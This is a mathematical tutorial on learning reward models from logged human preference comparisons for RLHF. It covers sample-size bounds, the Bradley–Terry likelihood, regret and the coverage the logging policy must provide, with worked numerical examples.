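# Learning a reward model from logged preferences: how much data is needed and what the logging policy must cover

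## What is being learned, from what data, and how is success measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, to these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to favour high-scoring responses. The method relies on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

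In the offline version of the problem, the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this with the online version, in which the learner can collect more. An offline learner cannot ask for a judgement on a response that is missing from the data. How well it can do depends on how many comparisons there are and which responses they include.

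### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is a possible reply. A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy because it samples its responses at random, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and each exchange ends with the response. This one-step problem is called a contextual bandit.

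The logging policy is the fixed policy that produced the responses in the data. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which one the annotator preferred, and n is the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on the answers of many language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

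Those two responses came from different models. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) allows this, because it lets the pair come from any joint distribution. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses the simplest arrangement, in which both responses are drawn independently from one policy.

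Many training methods also use a reference policy and penalize the new policy for moving away from it. The reference is usually the logging policy, but not always. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers like to reuse public preference data, and that the model that generated those data may be unavailable. In that case, the paper trains a substitute model on the preferred responses and uses it as the reference.

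### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

To learn from labels, one needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a true reward r⋆(x, y), which nobody observes, and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.73 and a difference of 3 into 0.95. So the better response is not always preferred, and a single label is weak evidence of which response is better.

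A reward model greatly simplifies how people judge text, because it reduces everything that goes into a judgment to one number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process and gives the example of a rater comparing two answers to a medical question. The rater's choice does not reveal how they weighed caution against concision, or how they would judge two longer answers.

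Maximum likelihood is the usual way to fit the reward. It selects, from a class of candidate functions, the one under which the observed labels were most probable. Write yᵢ⁺ for the response that won comparison i and yᵢ⁻ for the one that lost. Taking logarithms and changing the sign turns the likelihood into a loss to minimise:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

A candidate reward model that scores the two responses equally has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on that comparison. The loss is 0.13 if it scores the winner higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores the loser higher by 2. This is ordinary logistic regression, with the difference in reward predicting the label.

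If the data contain only two responses, A and B, and B wins w of m comparisons, then B's fitted reward minus A's is log(w / (m − w)). With many responses, a computer minimises the loss numerically, and the candidate reward functions need some structure. Zhu and colleagues use a linear reward, θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features and θ is the list of weights to learn. The features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed. Liu and colleagues report 768 features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

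### Comparisons fix only differences within a prompt

Suppose one adds to the reward an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The model's prediction for a pair becomes

σ([r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)]) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probability of each label unchanged, because the shift cancels when two responses are compared. The two reward functions therefore can't be distinguished with any amount of data. This ambiguity is harmless here because a policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that rewards differing by such a shift also lead to the same optimal policy when there is a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

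Researchers pick a convention to single out one reward function. For each prompt, Kang subtracts the average reward under the logging policy. Another option is to set one response's reward to zero and measure the others relative to it. Either way, uncertainty about a single response's reward is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) builds a baseline into its algorithm, which scores a policy by its reward minus that of a fixed reference distribution.

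Preference labels can determine the scale of the reward, but not its level. Doubling all rewards turns a difference of 0.5 into 1 and raises the winning probability from 0.62 to 0.73, a change that would be detectable with enough labels.

### An example with three responses

A small example shows what can and cannot be learned from a log. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The logging policy produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, so the best response is also the rarest. Each comparison uses two responses drawn independently from this policy. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the expected numbers are as follows.

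| Pair drawn | Probability | Expected number | Chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.468 | 468 | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.012 | 12 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 0.008 | 8 | 0.62 |
| The same response twice | 0.512 | 512 | none is better |

More than half of the log is useless for choosing between candidate reward models because both draws give the same response. The reward difference is then zero under every candidate, so each has a loss of log 2 whatever the label.

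In the rest of the log, about 468 comparisons are between A and B, and only about 20 are between C and another response. The effect on the fit can be measured with the Fisher information, which describes how precisely the data determine a parameter. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives its form for the Bradley–Terry model. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about the difference between the two responses' rewards, where p is the probability that one of them wins. The comparisons of A with B contribute about 468 × 0.235 = 110 in total, so the standard error of B's reward relative to A is roughly 1/√110, or 0.1. Those involving C contribute only about 4.2, which gives C's reward a standard error of about 0.5.

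C's true lead over B is also 0.5, so a thousand comparisons leave real doubt about which response is best, although they make the order of A and B almost certain. A few labels can change C's fitted reward substantially. Using only C's 12 comparisons with A, the fitted reward is log(9/3) = 1.10 if C wins nine and log(7/5) = 0.34 if it wins seven. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of n, this logging policy would have to supply about 24,000 comparisons to reduce the standard error of C's reward to 0.1.

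### Regret, and what a guarantee promises

The reward model is a means to a policy, so the policy is what gets the grade. Its value J(π) is the expected true reward of a response when prompts come from their usual distribution and responses from π. Regret is the value of a comparison policy minus the value of the learned policy:

Regret = J(comparison policy) − J(learned policy).

The comparison policy is usually the best one available, though Zhan and colleagues allow any policy the learner hopes to match. In the example, the best policy always answers C and has value 1. A learner that chooses B has regret 0.5. The logging policy has value 0.39 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.205, so its regret is 0.795. Adding f(x) to the reward changes both policies' values by the same amount, so regret is well defined even though the reward's level is not determined.

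In online learning, regret is the sum of what the learner lost in each round while it was still experimenting. As Kang observes, an offline learner does not act while the log is being collected, so the sensible measure is the loss of the final policy. Poor responses in the log don't add to this loss and may even be instructive. Some methods include the penalty for leaving the reference policy in the value they aim to maximise. The loss measured in that value is called the regularised regret, and it can behave quite differently from the unregularised loss.

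Theorems in this area typically bound regret by ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random draw of the prompts, responses and labels in the log. Even a sound method can do badly on an unlucky log, and δ is an upper limit on the chance of drawing one for which the bound fails. It is not a proportion of users or prompts. Regret is an average over prompts, so with rewards between 0 and 1, a policy with regret 0.01 might be slightly wrong on every prompt or entirely wrong on one in a hundred.

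A bound on the error that holds with a given probability can be used to calculate how much data is needed. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, start from the simplest case, Hoeffding's inequality for an average of independent observations between 0 and 1. Applied to the share of comparisons that B wins against A, it puts the error below √(log(2/δ) / 2m) with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of such comparisons. An error of 0.05 with δ = 0.05 therefore takes 738 comparisons. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises that to only about 1,060, because m depends on δ through a logarithm. Halving the error to 0.025 instead raises it to about 2,950, since an error that shrinks like 1/√m takes four times as much data to halve.

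A result of this kind is an upper bound, meaning that a particular method needs at most a stated number of comparisons on any problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound, as Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial*, is a number of samples below which every method fails on at least one such problem. When the two bounds match, no method can do better in the worst case. Most statements leave out constant factors, but Jiang and Xie warn against leaving out too much, because a quantity that looks like a constant may be far larger than any factor that depends on ε.

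### Two standing assumptions

Almost every bound requires realisability, meaning that the class of functions the learner is fitting contains the true reward, up to a constant that can differ for each prompt. Without realisability, more data brings the fit closer to the best function in the class, but that function may still rank responses wrongly. Zhu and colleagues assume a reward linear in fixed features, and acknowledge that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, also adjusted the features during reward training. Zhan and colleagues allow general classes, including neural networks. A richer class makes realisability more plausible but needs more data, and covering numbers measure this richness.

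The bounds also assume that rewards lie in a known range, such as 0 to some r_max, partly because the maximum-likelihood fit may not exist otherwise. Bong and Rinaldo recall the old result that a finite and unique solution exists only if, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten one in the other. If C wins every comparison it enters, the likelihood keeps rising as its reward goes to infinity. In the example with n = 1,000, this sort of failure occurs in about one log in 500. With n = 100, C either never wins or never loses in about two logs out of three (never appearing counts as both). Bounding the reward keeps the fit finite but does not make the estimate of C any better informed.

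The other reason for bounding rewards is that it keeps the slope of the logistic function above a fixed level, so accurate preference probabilities imply accurate reward differences. The slope is about 0.2 at a reward difference of 1, but about 0.00005 at a difference of 10, where even a large error in the reward hardly changes the preference probability.

### Where the problem comes from

Ranking from paired comparisons is much older than language models. According to *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017), L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of comparative judgement in 1927. Ernst Zermelo described what is now the Bradley–Terry model soon afterwards. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it independently in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). The classical setting has a limited number of items,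 each with its own score, and the three-response example fits this setting. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could compare, so its reward model must use what it learns from some responses to score others.

The problem also draws on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of decisions that a different policy made. Jiang and Xie motivate it with applications involving patients, students and users, who are hard to simulate well and could be harmed by careless experiments. The records normally contain numerical rewards and often cover many successive decisions, in which case realisability alone is often not enough. Preference data for single responses avoid this multi-step difficulty but omit the numerical rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adapts an offline algorithm from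 numerical scores to preferences by changing only the reward-fitting step, from squared-error to logistic regression.

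## How closely does the fitted model match preferences on the logged data?

With a finite log, a wrong reward function can by chance have a higher likelihood than the true one. Bounds on the maximum-likelihood fit start from the probability of this, first for one wrong function and then for a whole class of functions.

### Why a wrong function rarely beats the true one

Suppose a finite class F of reward functions includes the true one, r⋆. Let z be a prompt with its two responses, and let P_r(o | z) be the probability that r gives to label o. A wrong function r has at least as high a likelihood as r⋆ when the product of the ratios P_r(oᵢ | zᵢ) / P_r⋆(oᵢ | zᵢ) over the whole log is at least 1, or equivalently, when the product of their square roots is at least 1.

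Taking square roots looks pointless, but the proof depends on it. When the labels come from r⋆, the ratio itself has an expected value of 1 for every r, so it can't separate good candidates from bad ones. The expected value of its square root is

Σₒ P_r⋆(o | z) √(P_r(o | z) / P_r⋆(o | z)) = Σₒ √(P_r(o | z) P_r⋆(o | z)),

which is below 1 unless the two functions predict the same label probabilities. This sum is the overlap of the two label distributions. One minus the overlap, averaged over the pairs that the logging process produces, is the squared Hellinger distance H²(r). For a pair on which one function predicts 0.50 and the other 0.73, it is 0.029.

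By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches 1 is no more than its expected value. The comparisons are independent, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values:

P(r matches or beats r⋆) ≤ (1 − H²(r))ⁿ ≤ exp(−nH²(r)).

In the example with responses A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, a function that swaps the rewards of A and B has an H² of 0.0144. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance that it fits the logged data better than the true rewards do is below one in a million. A function that gives C a reward of 0 instead of 1 is wrong only on the 2% of comparisons that include C, so its H² is just 0.00059. Its chance of fitting better than the true rewards is at most 0.56 with 1,000 comparisons and at most 0.003 with 10,000.

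Any of the wrong functions might be the lucky one. The chance that at least one function with H² above some level t beats the truth is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is at most |F| exp(−nt). This step is called a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t shows that the fitted function r̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(r̂) ≤ log(|F| / δ) / n.

With |F| = 1,000,000, δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the natural logarithm of |F|/δ is 18.42 and H² is at most 0.00184.

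The required number of comparisons n grows slowly as δ shrinks. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises the logarithm to 27.6, so 15,000 comparisons give the same limit on H² as 10,000 did. A δ of one in a billion takes 18,750. With H² held at 0.00184, the failure probability |F| exp(−nH²) drops from 0.01 at 10,000 comparisons to one in ten billion at 20,000. Squaring the number of candidates from 10⁶ to 10¹² raises the required n by only 75%.

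The argument still works if the optimiser stops at a function whose total log-likelihood is c below the maximum. Markov's inequality then introduces an extra factor of e^(c/2), and the limit becomes (log(|F|/δ) + c/2)/n. If the average training loss on 10,000 comparisons is 0.001 above its minimum, then c = 10, and the limit in the example rises from 0.00184 to 0.00234.

### Infinite classes: covering and bracketing numbers

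The weights of a linear reward vary continuously, so |F| is infinite and a union bound over all of F is useless. But nearly equal functions assign nearly equal likelihoods to the logged data, so it is enough to count functions that differ noticeably.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of the function class in the standard way, by its covering number N(ε). This is the size of the smallest ε-net, a finite set of functions from the class such that every function in the class is within ε of a member of the set for every prompt and response.

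Likelihood proofs often use a related count called the bracketing number. Zhan and colleagues define an ε-bracket as a lower and an upper function on the labels, where the lower is never above the upper and the gaps for the two labels sum to at most ε on every pair. The bracketing number is the smallest number of ε-brackets needed for every P_r in the class to lie inside at least one. The upper function assigns the logged data at least as high a likelihood as any function in its bracket, so one application of Markov's inequality handles the whole bracket.

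The upper function isn't quite a probability distribution, since its two values can add up to 1 + ε. Allowing for this, and for the distance between the upper function and the P_r below it, its average overlap with the truth is at most 1 − H²(r)/2 + ε. The rest of the proof goes through as before. With ε = 1/n,

H²(r̂) ≤ 2 (log(N_b(1/n) / δ) + 1) / n,

where N_b is the bracketing number. Compared with the finite case, the bound has lost a factor of two and gained a small constant.

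Because a comparison has only two possible labels, the two counts are of the same order. Zhan and colleagues take a net of preference probabilities with radius ε/4, then lower and raise both label probabilities by ε/4 to make each bracket. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so a net of rewards with radius ε/2 gives a net of probabilities with radius ε/4, and therefore N_b(ε) ≤ N(ε/2).

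For linear rewards, let d be the number of features, R the greatest length of a feature vector and B the greatest length of the weight vector. Moving the weights by η changes any reward by at most Rη. A ball of radius B in d dimensions can be covered by (1 + 2B/η)^d balls of radius η. Hence

log N(ε) ≤ d log(1 + 2BR/ε),

which is of order d log(BR/ε), the result that Zhan and colleagues state for the Bradley–Terry model. The precision ε sits inside a logarithm, so the number of features matters far more than how finely one counts.

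With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, BR = 1/2 and 10,000 comparisons, the bracketing bound on H² is about 1.5. H² can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't restrict it. Lowering the bound to 0.00184, the value in the finite example, would take about 14 million comparisons.

The bound is much smaller when the reward has structure. If only 10 of the 768 weights are non-zero, there are about e^51 ways to choose those 10, and each choice leaves only 10 dimensions to cover. At 10,000 comparisons, this lowers the bound from 1.5 to 0.03. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) proves that this kind of saving has a limit. With k non-zero weights, no method can guarantee a squared error below order k log(1 + s/2k)/n, where s is the number of independent directions in the data. For k = 10 and s = 768, the numerator is about 37.

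### What the counts mean for large neural networks

A network with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(112 billion) functions, so the finite-class bound applies to it in principle. But log|F| could be as high as 78 billion, in which case the bound would stay above 1 until the dataset contained that many comparisons.

Such a reward model may still fit well, because an upper bound above 1 is consistent with any outcome. The count includes every setting of the parameters, but training starts from a pretrained model and reaches only some of those settings. A raw count also doesn't distinguish a network that has learned general features from one of the same size with random weights. When developers freeze the network and train only a final linear layer, the relevant dimension is the number of features in that layer, and the linear bounds apply if the true reward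 is linear in those features. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) cautions that a linear maximum-likelihood bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models whose features are trained jointly with the last layer.

Another option is to use Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible the class is on the data at hand by how well its functions can match random signs attached to the logged comparisons. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the squared error in reward differences by a multiple of this complexity plus a term of order √(log(2/δ)/n). This avoids counting functions, but the second term shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the likelihood argument gives a squared error that shrinks like 1/n. If a network can memorise random labels, its complexity is close to the maximum and this bound is uninformative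 too.

### From label probabilities to reward differences

The first step in converting H² into an error in reward differences is to convert it into an error in preference probabilities. If two label distributions give the first response probabilities p and q of winning, then (p − q)² is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance between them. In the worked case, the root-mean-square error in the predicted probability is therefore at most √(2 × 0.00184) ≈ 0.061.

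The next step uses the slope of the logistic function. Suppose that every reward difference in the class lies between −D and D. The slope is smallest at the ends of that range, and its inverse there is

κ = 1/σ′(D) = 2 + e^D + e^(−D).

The error in a reward difference is at most κ times the error in the corresponding probability, so its mean square is at most 2κ²H². With D = 1, κ is 5.09 and the root-mean-square error in reward differences is at most 5.09 × 0.061, or about 0.31.

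The mean squared error of 0.095 is an average over logged pairs, so it can be small even when errors on rare pairs are large. If all of the error fell on the 2% of comparisons involving C, the error on those comparisons could be as large as the range allows. Whether that matters depends on how often the learned policy produces C, which is a question of coverage.

With D = 5, κ is about 150 and the same calculation gives 9.1. The error in a difference can't exceed 10 anyway, so 10,000 comparisons guarantee almost nothing. κ² multiplies H², and H² shrinks like 1/n, so the number of comparisons needed for a fixed accuracy grows with κ². The sample size in Zhan and colleagues' main theorem includes this κ² factor.

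### Can the exponential cost of large reward differences be avoided?

Part of the looseness comes from converting through probabilities, which treats an error of 0.01 the same everywhere on the scale. But a change from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles how often the less favored response wins, and is much easier to detect than a change from 0.51 to 0.50. H² already reflects this difference, and a direct conversion uses it.

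Write each winning probability as sin²θ. The overlap of two label distributions is then the cosine of the difference between their angles, and θ changes with the reward difference at a rate of √σ′/2, which is at least 1/(2√κ). For angles in this range, one minus the cosine of a gap φ is at least 4φ²/π². Putting these together,

mean squared error in reward differences ≤ π² κ H².

The factor is now κ instead of κ². This agrees with the Fisher information in the three-response example, where each comparison contributed p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic function. The next table gives the number of comparisons needed to guarantee a root-mean-square error of 0.31 under each conversion, with |F| = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01.

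| Largest reward difference | κ | Comparisons, using κ² | Comparisons, using κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 35,000 | 18,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 189,000 | 42,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 8.7 million | 287,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 188 billion | 42 million |

The remaining factor still grows like e^D, and for some logs no method can remove it. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 5.5, and the log contains only comparisons of each with a poor response whose reward is 0. The good responses win 99.3% and 99.6% of the time. Estimating the 0.5 gap between their rewards with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 6,350 comparisons of each, or 12,700 in all. With direct comparisons between the two, 68 would have been enough.

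Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor in earlier bounds to such one-sided comparisons. They remove it in the online setting with an algorithm that repeatedly replaces the policy supplying the second response with a better one, so that the two responses stay close in quality. The algorithm needs on the order of d R_max⁷/ε² samples, up to logarithms, where R_max is the width of the reward range and ε is the permitted regret. At a range of 5, R_max⁷ is 78,125, which is more than κ² (about 22,600), and it becomes the smaller factor only at wider ranges.

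Two papers from September 2026 extend the online result to general reward classes. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs the response that currently looks best with another chosen partly because the difference between them is uncertain. The number of rounds with large reward errors can still be exponential in the reward range, but it grows only logarithmically with the total number of rounds. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) chooses both responses together and also confines κ to a lower-order term. All of these methods must choose the next comparison, which an offline learner can't do.

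For a fixed log, replacing the worst slope in the whole range with the slopes at the differences actually compared can tighten the bound. For linear rewards, *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) builds a confidence set whose shape follows the local slope, whereas the older approach enlarges an ellipsoid by κ in every direction. In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model* (2020), the width of the maximum-likelihood confidence interval does not depend directly on the worst slope, but the minimum sample size for the bound to hold still does.

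Recent work on offline preference theory has generally not addressed this. The preference bound in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (June 2026) still has constants that depend on the smallest slope over the range of possible returns. So the exponential factor can be reduced offline when the log contains many close contests, but not when the contests are one-sided.

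The number of samples needed can also grow exponentially because of poor coverage, even when every label is informative. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites examples in which the policy that supplies the data almost never produces the best response, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/β. A better conversion from probabilities to rewards would not reduce the number needed in these examples.

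### The bound for linear rewards

The counting argument for linear rewards gives a mean squared error of order d log(n)/n. Zhu and colleagues remove the extra logarithm of n by analysing the logistic loss directly. Their Lemma 3.1 holds for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ:

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_(Σ + λI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²).

Here θ̂ and θ⋆ are the fitted and true weights, C is a constant, γ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic function (so 1/γ plays the part of κ), and Σ is the data covariance matrix,

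Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ (φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₁) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₂)) (φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₁) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ₂))ᵀ.

With λ = 0, the square of the norm on the left is (θ̂ − θ⋆)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ⋆), which is the squared error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the logged comparisons. This is the same kind of error as before, measured on the actual log instead of on average over possible logs. The lemma treats the prompts and responses as fixed, so δ covers only the randomness of the labels.

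In the three-response example, each response has its own feature and Σ contains the share of comparisons between each pair. If the fit is right about A and B but puts C's reward one unit too low, the squared norm of the error is the share of comparisons that include C, 0.012 + 0.008 = 0.02, so the norm is 0.14. An equally large error in A's reward alone has a norm of √(0.468 + 0.012), or 0.69. A small value on the left of the lemma therefore limits the error in A's reward much more tightly than the error in C's.

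If no logged pair differs in a certain feature, Σ gives no weight to an error in that feature's coefficient. Adding λI gives errors in every direction some weight, but also adds the term λB² under the root in the bound. Zhu and colleagues show that λ can be zero when Σ is invertible, and otherwise suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal.

The lemma sets γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of LB, where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. But two feature vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so reward differences can reach 2LB. The paper's later bound for rankings split into pairs uses 2LB, and Zhan and colleagues quote the resulting sample size with a factor of e^(4LB). When LB = 1, using 2LB instead of LB raises 1/γ² from about 26 to about 91.

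### When the class omits the true reward

All of these bounds assume realisability. Without it, the fit approaches the function in the class whose label probabilities on the logged pairs are closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected difference in log-likelihood. The remaining gap is an approximation error, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that it need not vanish as preference data grows.

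Suppose the reward model is a linear function of response length, and responses A, C and B have lengths 1, 1.5 and 2. Most of the logged comparisons are between A and B, so the fitted reward of B exceeds that of A by close to the true difference of 0.5. The fitted reward of C must then fall halfway between them, although C is the best of the three. A learner that picks the response with the highest fitted reward chooses B and has a regret of 0.5, however many comparisons it has.

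The true reward may contain a part b(x) that depends only on the prompt, such as an annotator's tendency to score answers to hard questions low. The model class does not need to represent b(x), because it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Pointwise or Pairwise* on this case. They assume that the true reward is a function in the class plus an arbitrary b(x), which they call weak realisability.

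The data are numerical rewards instead of preference labels, which makes it possible to compare two ways of fitting the same data. Pointwise regression fits each observed reward by least squares, while pairwise regression fits the differences between rewards of responses to the same prompt. The data contain N_x prompts with N_a responses each, or N = N_x N_a observations. Both theorems bound the mean squared error after subtracting each prompt's average reward, since only the remainder affects the choice of response.

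For a finite class, let M be the largest value any function in the class takes, R_max a limit on the observed rewards, σ² the noise variance and ε_mis the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves against the true reward. Up to constants, except for the factor of two, the bounds are:

- Pointwise: 2ε_mis + ((M² + M R_max)/N_x + σ²/N) log(|F|/δ)
- Pairwise: (M²/N_x + (σ² + M R_max)/N) log(|F|/δ)

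The pairwise bound has no ε_mis because the part of the reward that the class can't represent cancels. It also divides the term in R_max by the total number of observations instead of the number of prompts. Both bounds keep the term M²/N_x, since extra responses to old prompts do not by themselves show how the model will do on new ones. The same caution applies to preference logs with many pairs per prompt, because those pairs are not the independent draws that the likelihood proof assumes.

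Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which the gap between the methods affects decisions. With enough prompts, the policy that picks the highest pointwise score has positive regret with high probability. The pairwise version has zero regret with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of prompts grows.

For linear classes neither method always wins. The pairwise error is of order

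σ²d_c/N + R_max² α_c² d_c/N²,

up to logarithms, where d_c is the number of feature directions that vary among responses to the same prompt, and α_c is large when some of that variation is rare. The pointwise bound contains ε_mis and related terms, plus σ²d/N + R_max² α₀² d/N², where α₀ measures rarity in the raw features. If almost every response to a prompt has the same features, few pairs reveal a difference and α_c is large, while absolute rewards may still identify the weights. Pairwise fitting therefore removes bias but can raise the variance.

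One simulation used 200 prompts with eight responses each. When the rewards had no shift that depended only on the prompt, pointwise regression had lower regret in every instance where the logging policy sometimes chose the less favoured kind of response. When the policy chose that kind 2% of the time, a large enough shift gave pointwise regression the higher regret.

The paper's main language-model experiment used 1,000 prompts from seven data sets. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models scored them. The researchers fitted linear models to 3,072 features from the language model's final layer, training on 800 prompts and testing on the other 200. With at least 64 scored responses per training prompt, the pairwise method had significantly lower regret under all three sets of scores. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0%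 and 24.0%.

Those gains depended on many responses per prompt, whereas a typical preference log has two. The scores also came from reward models, so the experiment did not test noisy human choices. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss under the Bradley–Terry model. Their results show that comparing responses to the same prompt can cancel the error from a missing prompt-level term, but not the error from a missing feature that distinguishes those responses, as in the length example.

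## What does it mean for logged data to cover a policy?

A log covers a policy when a reward model that is accurate on the logged responses is also accurate on the responses the policy would produce. Coverage can be missing, but more often it is a matter of degree.

### Responses that the log never contains

The most basic requirement is support overlap, meaning that the logging policy gives positive probability to every response the evaluated policy may produce. Suppose that in the three-response example the logging policy produces A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4 and C never. Two reward functions could both give A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 0.5, while one gives C a reward of 1 and the other gives it 0. Since no comparison includes C, any log, however long, has the same likelihood under both functions. But C is the best response under the first function and tied with A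 for worst under the second.

The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it answers C with probability p, its regret is at least (1 − p)/2 when C is worth 1 and at least p/2 when C is worth 0. The larger of these bounds is at least 0.25, however the learner uses the data.

A language model normally gives every string of words a positive probability, so support overlap often holds, but a response with a tiny probability may never appear in the log. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four responses, here called P, Q, R and S. The logging policy produces P half of the time, Q and R with probability 1/(2n) each, and S otherwise. Two candidate reward functions agree that P is worth 0.5 and S is worth 0. One assigns 1 to Q and 0 to R, and the other does the reverse. A log of n comparisons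 contains 2n draws, each of which misses both Q and R with probability 1 − 1/n. For large n, about e⁻², or 13.5%, of logs therefore contain neither, and the two functions fit those logs equally well.

Coverage also depends on how the responses are paired. When every response has its own reward, Zhu and colleagues require the comparisons to form a connected graph, in which a line joins two responses if annotators compared them. Suppose annotators compare A only with B, and C only with a fourth response D. All four responses are in the log, but adding 1 to the rewards of both C and D changes no label probability, so we can't tell from the log whether C is better than A. Drawing both responses independently from one policy avoids this problem in a long enough log, because every pair the policy can produce eventually appears.

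### How shared features can fill a gap

In the argument about C, we assumed that its reward could be anything. Suppose instead that the reward is proportional to a single feature, the number of the user's questions a response answers. A answers none, B answers one and C answers two. The true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 fit this model with a weight of 0.5. Comparisons of A with B are enough to estimate the weight, and the weight determines C's reward.

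The 468 comparisons of A with B in the earlier log gave a standard error of about 0.1 for the difference between their rewards. C's reward relative to A is twice that difference, so its standard error is about 0.2, even with no comparisons that include C. When C had a separate reward, the 20 comparisons that included it gave a standard error of about 0.5.

More generally, when rewards are linear in the features, the learner can rank an unlogged response against a logged one if the difference between their features is a linear combination of the feature differences within logged pairs. This ranking depends entirely on the linear model being correct, because the comparisons of A with B would look the same even if answering the second question made a response worse.

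### From reward error to value error

When support overlap holds, a short calculation connects the error on logged pairs to the error in a policy's value. Write μ for the logging policy and e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − r⋆(x, y) for the error of the fitted reward. The mean squared error on logged pairs is

MSE = E[(e(x, y) − e(x, y′))²], with y and y′ drawn independently from μ.

Let Ĵ(π) be the value of π according to the fitted reward. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the quantity to estimate is the value of π relative to the logging policy, J(π) − J(μ). The error in this estimate is

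[Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] − [J(π) − J(μ)] = E[e(x, y) − e(x, y′)], with y from π and y′ from μ.

The next step, a change of measure, rewrites this as an average over logged pairs. Drawing y from μ instead of π is harmless if each draw receives the weight π(y | x)/μ(y | x), which makes up for how much more or less often π produces that response:

E[(π(y | x)/μ(y | x)) × (e(x, y) − e(x, y′))], with y and y′ both from μ.

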